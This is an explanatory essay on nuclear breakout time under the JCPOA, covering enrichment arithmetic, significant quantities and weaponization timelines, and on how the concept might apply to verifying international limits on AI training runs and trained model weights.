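# Nuclear breakout time and weaponization as an analogy for trained AI weights

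## What breakout time measures and why it is applied to AI

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon, not counting the time to build the weapon itself. The term comes from nuclear non-proliferation and is best known from the case of Iran. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year. That deal is now defunct (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*), but the measure is still used. Writers on AI policy have adopted it because they face a roughly similar problem. If countries agree to limit the training of AI models, someone has to work out how long a cheating country would need to exceed the limit, and whether the others could notice and react in that time.

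Breakout time is useful only when compared with the time needed to react. Olli Heinonen once headed safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and facilities. In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet from shortly before the deal, he treats the breakout time an agreement needs as the time to detect a violation plus the time to bring the violator back into compliance. A breakout time of three months is too short if detection and response together take four.

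### From natural uranium to weapons-grade uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) gives the mixture as about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234. Of these, only U-235 is fissile, meaning that neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split its nucleus. Each split releases more neutrons, so enough fissile material in one place can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Only fast neutrons can split U-238, and it cannot sustain a chain reaction.

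In discussions of weapons, "fissile material" mainly means highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Iran's breakout figures are about uranium. A reactor makes plutonium by irradiating uranium fuel, and a chemical plant then separates it from the spent fuel. The JCPOA closed the plutonium route with separate restrictions.

Enrichment raises the share of U-235 in uranium. Mines usually supply uranium as yellowcake, an oxide concentrate, and a conversion plant turns it into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. Gas centrifuges then spin the gas at high speed (Kerr 2012, *Iran's Nuclear Program*). The slightly heavier molecules that carry U-238 drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in U-235. One pass enriches the gas very little, so operators connect many centrifuges in stages, with each stage feeding its richer gas to the next.

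The IAEA's main enrichment threshold is 20% U-235. Uranium below it is low-enriched, and uranium at or above it is highly enriched. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5% U-235, some research reactors use fuel at 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2026). Uranium enriched to about 90% or more is called "weapons-grade".

These percentages make the remaining work look larger than it is. Suppose a plant enriches 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 7 kg of U-235, without losing any of the U-235. To reach 3.5% enrichment, the level of most of Iran's stock at the time of the deal, its centrifuges must remove 800 kg of unwanted material, leaving 200 kg of uranium. To reach 90%, they need to remove only about 192 kg more, leaving just under 8 kg. Real plants leave some U-235 behind, and engineers measure enrichment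 effort with a more complicated formula, but a state with a stock of reactor fuel has still done most of the enrichment work. This is why the Congressional Research Service says the time needed to produce enough material for a bomb depends on enrichment capacity and on the size and U-235 content of the stockpile fed into the centrifuges.

### How much is enough for one weapon

"Enough for one weapon" usually means the IAEA's significant quantity, which the agency defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded." This is 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. For uranium containing less than 20% U-235, which a state would still have to enrich, it is 75 kg of U-235, which the IAEA equates with 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

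The 25 kg is the weight of the U-235 alone. At 90% enrichment, the uranium containing it weighs about 28 kg in total, which is why other accounts give slightly different figures. Heinonen's fact sheet, for instance, puts a significant quantity at about 27 kg of uranium, the total weight at a slightly higher enrichment.

Iran held 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium before Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors still cannot verify the stockpile's location or state, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. At 60% enrichment, that is roughly 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. None of it is weapons-grade, though, so Iran would still have to enrich it somewhat further to reach breakout as usually defined.

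Analysts disagree about how well the significant quantity matches the amount of material a real bomb needs. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to two common descriptions of it, as roughly the amount needed for one Nagasaki-type bomb and as the minimum for any bomb. The IAEA's figure includes an allowance for losses in manufacture, and the agency uses it to plan inspections. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg of plutonium instead of the IAEA's 8 kg. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group, proposed cutting the IAEA's values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. That would put the uranium figure near 3 kg.

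The choice of significant quantity matters because, with the same centrifuges, a smaller quantity means a shorter breakout time. It also affects budgets. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would require a chronically underfunded agency to inspect about twice as often. The significant quantity is based partly on physics and partly on a working convention, and so is any breakout time that relies on it.

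### Where breakout time stops

At the end of a breakout, a state has cylinders of uranium hexafluoride gas, enough for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, an explainer on breakout calculations, states explicitly that this milestone does not include building the bomb or making it ready for use.

Everything after that is weaponization, the work that turns fissile material into a deliverable nuclear weapon. Technicians have to convert the gas into a solid, make the metal core, assemble it with the explosives and other components (which a separate team may have developed in advance), and fit the result to a missile or other delivery vehicle. According to the Congressional Research Service, US government estimates of Iran's timeline separate the time needed to produce the uranium from the time then needed to complete a device suitable for explosive testing. A device that a state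 can test still needs more work before the state can deliver it, so the second period may not cover all of weaponization.

The IAEA's "conversion time" covers only part of this second stage, weaponization. The agency estimates that turning pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into finished metal components takes one to three weeks, or seven to ten days if the uranium is already metal. It assumes conditions that favour the bomb-maker, in which the facilities exist, the state has tested its processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the device are built, assembled and tested. The estimate also excludes transport of the material and final assembly.

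### Weights, training runs and inference

Current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. The network's design determines the operations, and the weights are the numbers used in them. The model learns its weights during training, and they contain everything it has learned. Anyone with the weights and the right software and chips can run the model.

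A training run is the computation that produces the weights. For a language model, the software starts with more or less random weights, has the model predict the next word in a piece of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one data centre with a large power supply. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic calculations the chips carry out. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of AI development that uses the most computing power.

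The main training run produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant or an agent. Post-training is the further training and adaptation that turn it into a usable system. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want, or use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's attempts and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sastry and colleagues, who call this stage "enhancement", wrote in February 2024 that it typically needs much less computing power than the main run. That assumption is probably less safe now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats post-training as large enough to need its own limit. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft prohibits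 post-training above 10²³ FLOP and any training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs from inputs, without changing its weights. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of the computing power of a training run, but a popular service performs a vast number of them, and Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI computing power already went to inference. A model's inference compute is the chips and energy used to run it. These chips can be the same ones that trained the model. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development between two rival countries, treats a developer's chips as a single pool divided among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety.

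### After a forbidden training run

Proposals for AI agreements concentrate on training because it is the step outsiders have the best chance of seeing. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls monitoring the computing resources used for training the most straightforward of the verifiable limits, since data centres and their power supplies are visible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is cautiously hopeful about such monitoring, concluding that with certain preparations, the main foreseeable problems would be ones that nuclear arms control has managed before.

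Writers who apply breakout time to AI mostly use it for a race still under way, before anyone has a forbidden model. *AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, defines it as the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to go from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones. Gan's "response window" is the time available for one country to act on the other's secret advance. In his calibration, the window shrinks during a pause because the stock of chips keeps growing.

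Suppose instead that someone has broken an agreement limiting training, and that by the time inspectors find out, the run is over and the finished weights are in storage. Whether breakout time helps to estimate how much time is left to act depends on what finished weights correspond to in the nuclear case. The two main candidates both appear in the same short appendix by Sastry and colleagues.

The main analogy in the appendix compares training to enrichment. Chips correspond to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants, and the trained model to enriched uranium, with a capability threshold in place of an enrichment threshold. On this view, finished weights are like a stock of fissile material. A violator that has them has completed its breakout, and the time left is however long the AI equivalent of weaponization takes.

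Later in the appendix, when discussing the limits of the analogy, Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing model weights. The closest they discuss is access to information about nuclear weapon design. Like a design, weights are information that a holder can copy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a related point against nuclear comparisons in general: trained models are software, whereas nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials. If weights are like a design, the scarce physical ingredient is inference compute, and the remaining breakout time is the time the holder needs to obtain it.

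| | Weights as fissile material | Weights as a weapon design |
|---|---|---|
| The training run corresponds to | Enrichment | The research that produces the design |
| The finished weights correspond to | A stock of weapons-grade uranium | A complete set of plans |
| The holder still needs | Post-training, tools and preparation for use, in the place of weaponization | Chips and energy to run the model, in the place of fissile material |
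| Time left after the run | The time that this further work takes | The time it takes to obtain enough inference compute |
| Inspectors would look for | The weights themselves | The chips that could run them |

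## How the JCPOA's one-year breakout time was set and calculated

The one-year breakout time was the target that the United States designed the JCPOA's limits to meet, but the deal itself does not state it. *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), limits Iran's centrifuges, stockpile of enriched uranium and enrichment level without mentioning breakout time. The target appears in the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a fact sheet on the framework that negotiators reached in Lausanne in April 2015. According to the fact sheet, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, and the framework would extend it to at least a year for at least ten years. On the White House's *Background Press Call on the Iran Framework Negotiations* the same day, a reporter mentioned that Iran's foreign minister was already complaining on Twitter about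 American "spin".

So Iran promised to keep to the limits, but not to stay a year away from a bomb's worth of uranium. Iran International's *US Officials*, a news report from the later talks on reviving the deal, describes the 12 months as a calculation underpinning the agreement. A rough version of that calculation requires one formula and a few assumptions.

### Why a year

The one-year figure came from bargaining as much as from analysis. *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces its first prominent mention to January 2014, when Gary Samore, who had recently left his post as the Obama administration's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, told an interviewer that the administration would settle for a year's notice if Iran rushed to produce weapons-grade uranium. He thought that would leave more than enough time to destroy the facility. In April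 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry told senators that the administration would try for more than a year but might accept six to twelve months, according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). By October he was calling a year the minimum. Samore later said the administration needed a year "in order to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies," as quoted in a critique written during the talks by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank.

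There was also a real argument for a long breakout time, because it has to cover both the detection delay (from the start of a violation to its discovery) and the response time (from discovery to a response that takes effect, including the time spent judging the evidence). A government that expects to be stopped in time also has less reason to start. According to Chin and Lincy, supporters of the one-year target had in mind detecting the violation, imposing new sanctions, and using force if the sanctions failed.

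At a plant that inspectors visit daily, the detection delay should be short, so most of the year was for the response. Critics doubted that this was enough time. *The Iran Time Bomb*, a Washington Post op-ed republished by the Bahraini research centre Derasat, argued that American intelligence agencies and national laboratories would spend months validating the evidence. The IAEA would then have to ask Iran for access and argue about the answers, which could take months more. The UN Security Council would need at least a few more months before new sanctions could begin to hurt Iran's economy. Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, likewise expected that it would take several months just to establish most violations.

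Others thought a year was more than enough. FPRI estimated that the United States or Israel would need no more than a few weeks to bomb the enrichment plants. According to Iran International, Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal in 2022 that six months would be enough to respond to an open breakout, by force if necessary.

These estimates differ mainly because they assume different responses. Air strikes take weeks, while sanctions may take more than a year and may not work at all. Chin and Lincy cite Robert Goldston, a Princeton physicist, who argued that no financial sanctions would change Iran's course once it had decided to openly break an agreement at an inspected plant. If he was right, the one-year target depended on the threat of force, and most of the year was time to check the evidence, try diplomacy and gather support before force was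 used.

### The limits that produced the year

Iran entered the final talks with about 19,000 installed centrifuges, roughly half of them running, and about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium. Almost all the machines were IR-1s, Iran's first-generation model. The main limits in the deal were these:

| What the deal limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1s, all at the Natanz plant | 10 years |
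| Enrichment level | 3.67% U-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (UF6) at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| The underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material; at most 1,044 IR-1s | 15 years |
| Separating plutonium from spent fuel | None | 15 years |
| The Arak reactor | A redesign that produces no weapons-grade plutonium in normal operation | No end date for the redesign; all its spent fuel leaves Iran for the reactor's lifetime |

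The JCPOA included a redesign of the Arak reactor because a one-year breakout time using uranium would mean little if Iran could get plutonium sooner. The heavy-water reactor Iran was building at Arak could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. *Annex I* required Iran to remove the reactor vessel and fill its openings with concrete, then rebuild the reactor with a power of no more than 20 megawatts. The agreed design would leave about 850 g of plutonium-239 in the core after each operating cycle of roughly 250 days, compared with the 8 kg of plutonium in a significant quantity.

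On the uranium side, the deal let Iran store its surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring rather than destroy them, but Iran could use them only to replace broken machines. It also had to remove the cascades (sets of centrifuges connected in stages) it used to test two more advanced models, the IR-2m and IR-4. Heinonen and Henderson had warned in June 2015 that keeping the research machines running would cut the breakout time to about eight months. The final text, agreed the following month, resolved most of this problem.

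### The enrichment formula

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The work needed to turn feed uranium into a richer product and a leaner waste is

SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses, in kilograms, of the uranium in the product, the waste (called "tails") and the feed. Each x is the share of U-235 in that uranium, written as a fraction, so 90% is 0.9, and ln is the natural logarithm. V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium becomes purer in either one. The formula subtracts the value of the feed from the combined value of the product and the tails.

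All the uranium in the feed (F) ends up in either the product (P) or the tails (W), so F = P + W. The same is true of the U-235 alone, so F·xf = P·xp + W·xw, where xf, xp and xw are the enrichment levels of the feed, product and tails. Combining the two equations gives F = P(xp − xw)/(xf − xw). The amount of product and the three enrichment levels therefore determine the amount of separative work.

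The worked cases below use these values:

| U-235 share | Where it occurs | V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Tails | 5.771 |
| 0.711% | Natural uranium | 4.869 |
| 3.67% | The permitted stockpile | 3.028 |
| 20% | Tails when starting from 60% uranium | 0.832 |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched uranium from 2021 | 0.081 |
| 90% | Weapons-grade product | 1.758 |

The Washington Institute has published a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, a physicist who worked on the first hydrogen bomb test, for the same calculation. With 0.4% tails, it gives 170.42 SWU per kilogram of 90% uranium made from natural uranium, 63.29 SWU from 3.67% uranium, and 17.70 SWU from 19.75% uranium. The formula above reproduces all three figures. By this measure, enriching uranium to 3.67% does about 63% of the work needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 19.75% does about 90% of that work. FPRI quotes two other physicists, Frank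 von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who call low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work."

### Three worked cases

Each case produces one significant quantity, 25 kg of U-235, which at 90% enrichment means 27.78 kg of uranium.

If Iran starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3% U-235 in the tails, it needs 27.78 × 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 6,062 kg of feed, of which 6,035 kg ends up as tails. The three terms of the formula are 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU. Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet uses a round figure of 5,000. The choice of tails concentration alone can produce a difference of this size. At 0.4%, the work drops to about 4,730 SWU, but the plant needs 8,000 kg of feed.

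Under the deal, though, Iran could also start from a stockpile of 300 kg of UF6 at 3.67%, which contains about 203 kg of uranium (the rest is fluorine). If it enriches this stock first and strips it only to the natural level of 0.711%, so that the tails can be reused as ordinary feed, it gets 6.7 kg of 90% uranium for about 350 SWU. The remaining 21.1 kg has to come from natural uranium, at 193 SWU per kilogram, which adds about 4,060 SWU. The total is roughly 4,400 SWU, about 18% less than without the stockpile.

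Converting this total into a time requires an annual output for each IR-1 centrifuge. Heinonen and Henderson, citing the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank, report that the US government assumed between 0.9 and 1.0 SWU per machine per year. At 0.9 SWU each, the 5,060 permitted machines produce 4,554 SWU a year. Dividing the unrounded total of 4,415 SWU by 4,554 gives 0.97 years, or 11.6 months, which is close to the official one year.

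For the period before the deal, the same method gives a breakout time of about 2.8 months, which fits the American estimate of two to three months. Iran had plenty of 3.67% uranium, so it needed only about 1,920 SWU to produce enough material for a bomb, and it had about 9,000 IR-1s running at 0.9 SWU a year each. The match may be partly luck, since this calculation leaves out start-up time and the idle machines that Iran could have switched on. *Uranium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, says the official estimate assumed that Iran would use every installed centrifuge.

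Changing one limit at a time shows why the negotiators needed both:

| | Plenty of 3.67% uranium | Only 300 kg of UF6 at 3.67% |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 IR-1s | 2.8 months | 6.5 months |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 5.1 months | 11.6 months |

Cutting only the centrifuges or only the stockpile would leave breakout time well short of a year. The stockpile cap lengthens it somewhat more, although the number of centrifuges got more public attention.

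Suppose Iran has uranium at 60%, as it did from 2021, and is willing to leave 20% in the tails. It then needs only 48.6 kg of feed, and the formula gives about 62 SWU, roughly a seventieth of the second case. The deal's 5,060 IR-1s could in theory do that in five days, though the method wastes U-235 because the tails are still highly enriched. With feed this rich, a limit on centrifuge numbers gives little protection, and the cap on the enrichment level matters much more.

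### How the assumptions change the answer

Each row of the next table changes one assumption in the second case, which used 5,060 IR-1s and the permitted stockpile and gave a result of 11.6 months.

| Changed assumption | Breakout time |
|---|---|
| Each IR-1 produces 0.66 SWU a year | 15.9 months |
| Each IR-1 produces 1.0 SWU a year | 10.5 months |
| Each IR-1 produces 1.3 SWU a year | 8.1 months |
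| The plant leaves 0.4% in the tails from natural uranium | 10.4 months |
| Reconfiguring the cascades takes a month before enrichment starts | 12.6 months |
| A tenth of the machines break at the start | 12.9 months |
| Iran makes a tenth more product to cover losses | 13.0 months |
| Iran reinstalls stored machines at 500 a month | 8.3 months |
| The bomb needs only 20 kg of 90% uranium | 7.7 months |
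| Iran wants material for two bombs | 25.8 months |

Centrifuge performance was the most disputed of these. The 0.66 SWU figure came from Tehran. The 1.3 comes from Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who said in 2014 that IR-1s yielded less than 2 SWU in practice. Heinonen and Henderson assumed that he was counting kilograms of UF6 and converted his figure to 1.3 for uranium alone, from which they derived a breakout time of seven or eight months. Because Salehi said "less than 2", 1.3 is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate. It is also higher than the fact sheet's average of 0.75 to 1 SWU for the installed machines. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a reply to critics of the framework, adds that Iran wanted a large stock of enriched uranium as quickly as possible and had little reason to run its machines below their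 real capacity for years. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) mentions a New York Times report that the United States had its own cascade of IR-1s for testing its assumptions. For the IR-1, 0.9 to 1.0 SWU looks like a reasonable range. Estimates that include advanced centrifuges are less certain because those machines have a much shorter public record.

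Reconfiguration affects breakout time because operators connect centrifuges differently for reactor fuel and for weapons-grade uranium. The *Uranium* chapter says the one-year estimate assumed the existing layout at Natanz, which was poorly suited to high enrichment. An operator could keep that layout and accept the inefficiency, or spend time changing the pipes and then enrich faster.

The other big dispute was over the centrifuges in storage. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, called it "laughable" to assume that Iran would dash for a bomb with 5,060 centrifuges and leave some 14,000 in storage. Brookings agreed that Iran would want to use them, but pointed out that workers must install, balance and spin up each machine, and that centrifuges tend to break when people rush. Iran installed about 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 in the following year.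 The row in the table uses the second year's pace, 500 a month, which still cuts the breakout time to a little over eight months. Kuperman's objection to the arithmetic was therefore reasonable, although inspectors would very probably see the machines leaving storage. FPRI was more pessimistic about storage, noting that North Korea had reversed similar measures faster than expected, and that analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security could not think of a way to disable Iran's centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo.

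The less uranium a bomb needs, the shorter the breakout time. Samore (2022), in *How Close Is Iran to the Bomb?*, says that documents from Iran's earlier weapons programme describe a design needing about 20 kg of 90% uranium, well below the 27.78 kg used here. Brookings replies that a country building its first bomb would probably want extra material as a margin for error, after risking so much to get it. A second bomb would take about 14 months at this rate, longer than the first, because the first uses up the permitted stockpile.

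### Objections to breakout estimates

This spread makes "one year" less exact than it sounds. Breakout would take 5.3 months if Salehi's rating and the 20 kg design are both right, but almost three years with Tehran's rating and two bombs. Samore compares estimating a breakout time to predicting a runner's time over a distance they have never run, and FPRI called Kerry's pledge "all but meaningless". Brookings defends the measure as a way of comparing scenarios, which seems right. A better centrifuge or a smaller bomb shortens the time both with and without the deal, so the deal still adds months under any of these assumptions. The figure is much weaker as a guarantee of twelve months. The uncertainty may also help deter Iran. The *Uranium* chapter points out that Iran could not be confident of its own breakout time either, because it had never produced weapons-grade uranium and might run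 into technical problems.

Breakout time also measures what a state could do, which is easy to mistake for what it intends. The Arms Control Association points out that every country has a breakout time, including those with no interest in a bomb. After Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, its breakout time fell by at least half within about a year. Yet a State Department report from June 2020 found that Iran was not engaged in the key activities for designing and developing a weapon. Iranian officials announced each step to the IAEA in advance and said they would reverse it in return for sanctions relief. Someone looking only at the breakout estimate would have concluded that Iran was rushing towards a bomb, when it was more likely bargaining. The Arms Control Association worries that this reading could be used to justify military strikes. FPRI, by contrast, complained that the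 administration was using Iran's supposed closeness to a bomb to sell a weak deal.

Still, inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but they cannot check whether a government has decided to build a bomb. A government can also change its mind much faster than it can install several thousand centrifuges. The Arms Control Association accepts this and calls the limits on breakout a critical part of the deal, but objects that they do not address the reasons a state might want a bomb, which need a separate policy.

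Secret plants are a more serious problem for the measure, because the calculation covers only the machines and material that inspectors know about. According to the Arms Control Association's explainer, American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use undeclared facilities, a route analysts call "sneak-out". The official breakout time therefore describes the less likely route. Officials on the White House press call acknowledged this and said it was why President Obama had given priority to inspections.

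The deal guarded against secret enrichment plants by monitoring the whole supply chain. Such a plant needs centrifuges and uranium, so the IAEA was to follow uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the production of key centrifuge parts for 20. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary during the talks, later argued that a rush to a bomb could not be both as secret and as fast as possible. Samore adds that Iran's previous attempts at secrecy failed. Foreign intelligence services exposed the Fordow plant while Iran was still building it, and a new secret plant would take years to complete. Brookings opposed destroying the surplus IR-1 centrifuges because Iran would then have needed a factory for spare machines, and a legal factory would have made illegal production harder to spot. Outsiders could not calculate a secret plant's breakout time, because they would not know how many centrifuges it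 had or when they started running.

The one-year figure is also based on material for a single bomb, but one untested device would do little to deter an attack. Testing it would use up the state's only bomb, and without a test nobody could be sure it works. FPRI distinguishes "nominal" breakout time, the usual one-bomb figure, from "effective" breakout time, which is how long a state needs to produce enough material to be reasonably certain of a usable weapon. FPRI thought even three bombs' worth would be a gamble for Iran. At the deal's limits, material for two bombs would take more than two years to produce, and material for three about 3.3 years. On this view, the nominal figure makes the danger look closer than it is.

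The best reason for keeping the one-bomb figure is that other countries know where the uranium is while it is in the centrifuges, but may not afterward. Samore expects that Iran would quickly move weapons-grade uranium out of the enrichment plant to protect it from air strikes, then do the remaining work in hidden places. The first bomb's worth therefore marks roughly the end of the period in which an attack on known buildings could stop the project. Even if Iran would be unwise to stop at one significant quantity, that amount is a sensible deadline for countries trying to respond.

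Breakout time could also fall if the stockpile grew. FPRI thought that 300 kg or any similar cap was fragile, because Iran would have to keep giving up new material to stay under it. Iran could exceed the cap and blame a broken conversion plant or a delayed shipment, and the breakout time would fall while diplomats argued about whether the excuse was real. A Belfer Center policy brief estimated that if Iran produced about 100 kg of low-enriched uranium a month, the breakout time would drop to half a year within a few months. The formula here gives a slower decline, reaching six months after about seven months of accumulation, but in both cases Iran would need no new centrifuges.

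The one-year breakout time was not meant to be permanent. Obama said of the framework that by years 13 to 15, with advanced centrifuges, breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero." Critics and supporters of the deal disagreed about when this would happen. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated a breakout time of about ten weeks from year 13 and less than three weeks by the end of year 16. The calculation took into account that after year eight Iran could build 400 advanced centrifuges a year (at first without their rotors), with the combined output of about 4,400 IR-1s, and that the stockpile cap would lapse after year 15. In the *Uranium* chapter, some contributors expect two to three months at year 15 and others a few weeks. According to the Arms Control Association's explainer, however, the limits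 on advanced machines would keep Iran's overall capacity unchanged in years 11 to 13.

Iran's long-term enrichment plan was confidential, so it is hard to tell from public documents when the breakout time would have started to fall. According to the *Uranium* chapter, the plan was reportedly for Iran to replace its IR-1s by the end of year 13 with a few thousand IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges, each three to five times as powerful as an IR-1. About 1,000 to 1,700 of these would match the capacity of 5,060 IR-1s, so if the reports were accurate, the breakout time would have started falling before year 13. Supporters replied that inspections would continue after the limits lapsed, and that without a deal Iran could have reached a breakout time of weeks or days much sooner. Both points are fair, but they defend the deal as a way of delaying the problem for ten to fifteen years.

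### The estimate from 2018 to early 2025

The delay turned out much shorter. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits until May 2019, and in January of that year the US director of national intelligence still put its breakout time at about 12 months. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, by Albright and Burkhard, gives 3.8 months for late February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6, and estimates based on the IAEA's June 2020 report ran from three to six months. In 2021 Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20%, then began enriching it to 60%, and added more advanced centrifuges. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, US officials concluded that year that the programme had advanced too far for a restored deal to bring back the 12 months, partly because Iran's engineers would keep what they had learned. By August 2022 Samore put the time at a few weeks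 for the first bomb's worth and a few months more for the second. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* later estimated that Iran could enrich its 60% stock into enough material for five to eight weapons in at most two weeks. That estimate seems to date from before the strikes of June 2025, since by then Iran had enough 60% uranium for more than eight weapons by the same method. It implies a capacity of around 20,000 SWU a year, more than four times what the deal allowed. By early 2025, enriching the uranium would probably have taken less time than any other part of building a bomb.

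## Weaponization and why it was left out of the clock

Breakout time leaves out weaponization, which the US government estimated separately. When the JCPOA talks ended in 2015, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about a year for everything except producing the fissile material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). They assumed Iran could do this work while its centrifuges were running, so the total time to a bomb was also about a year rather than two.

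### How the two timelines combine

A state needs enriched uranium before it can make the metal core and assemble the device, but it can do much of the work on the other components and on delivery earlier and separately.

Call the time needed to produce the material M, the time for all the work that can go ahead without it N, and the time for the final steps that need the material C. If a state starts everything at once, then

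time to a bomb = max(M, N) + C

where max(M, N) is whichever of the two is longer. If the state has secretly finished the other work beforehand, N drops out and the time is only M + C.

The next table applies this to American estimates from 2015 and 2022. It leaves out C, which the estimates of weaponization may already include.

| | Material (M) | Other work (N) | Total if both start together | Total if the other work is already done |
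|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, under the deal's limits | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2022 | 1 week | 12 months | 12 months | 1 week |

Iran's breakout time fell from a year to about a week between these dates, yet US estimates of the total time to a bomb hardly changed, because weaponization had become the slow part. But the guaranteed delay in the last column mostly disappeared. Under the deal's limits, Iran would have needed a year to enrich enough uranium at its declared plants, even if every other part of the bomb had been ready. By 2022 it would have needed only a week, plus time for the final steps.

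This is probably the best reason for timing the material alone. Other countries could rely on that delay without knowing how much secret work Iran had done. Officials also had more practical reasons. In an earlier edition of its report, the Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes a State Department official who called breakout useful for quantifying American goals, organising the talks on enrichment and "selling it politically". The Arms Control Association adds that making fissile material is arguably the hardest and most expensive step. Negotiators could also limit centrifuges but not what Iran's scientists already knew, and US intelligence had concluded in 2007 that Iran had the technical ability to build a bomb.

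Because breakout time excludes weaponization, it becomes less informative as it gets shorter. Once enrichment takes only a week, nearly all the time needed to build a weapon goes to weaponization, which other countries can barely observe.

### The IAEA's conversion times and timeliness goals

The IAEA plans its inspections on a similarly pessimistic assumption. Its conversion times, which run to the finished metal components and assume that everything else is ready, depend on the form of the material:

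| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% U-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA expects pure compounds to fall towards the lower end of the one-to-three-week range, and scrap and mixtures towards the upper end.

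These estimates influence how often inspectors visit. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the agency sets the frequency of inspections using its timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting the diversion of each category of material. If inspectors checked a store of highly enriched uranium gas only every three months, a state could take the gas the day after a visit and finish the metal components within three weeks, about ten weeks before the inspectors came back. Low-enriched uranium allows longer gaps between visits because the state would still have to enrich it further.

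The IAEA's categories treat highly enriched uranium the same whether it is enriched to 20% or 90%. Iran's 60% uranium, stored as a gas, was therefore already in the one-to-three-week category, even though Iran had not yet broken out in the usual sense. For a stock like Iran's, the IAEA's categories set a more cautious threshold than the American breakout estimate.

Conversion times are a reasonable basis for scheduling inspections but a poor forecast of when a particular state will have a bomb, because a state that has never made the components would probably need longer. In Iran, the weak point was work done outside its nuclear facilities, not the frequency of visits. Before June 2025, inspectors were at those facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times.

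### Why the other work is hard to detect and to time

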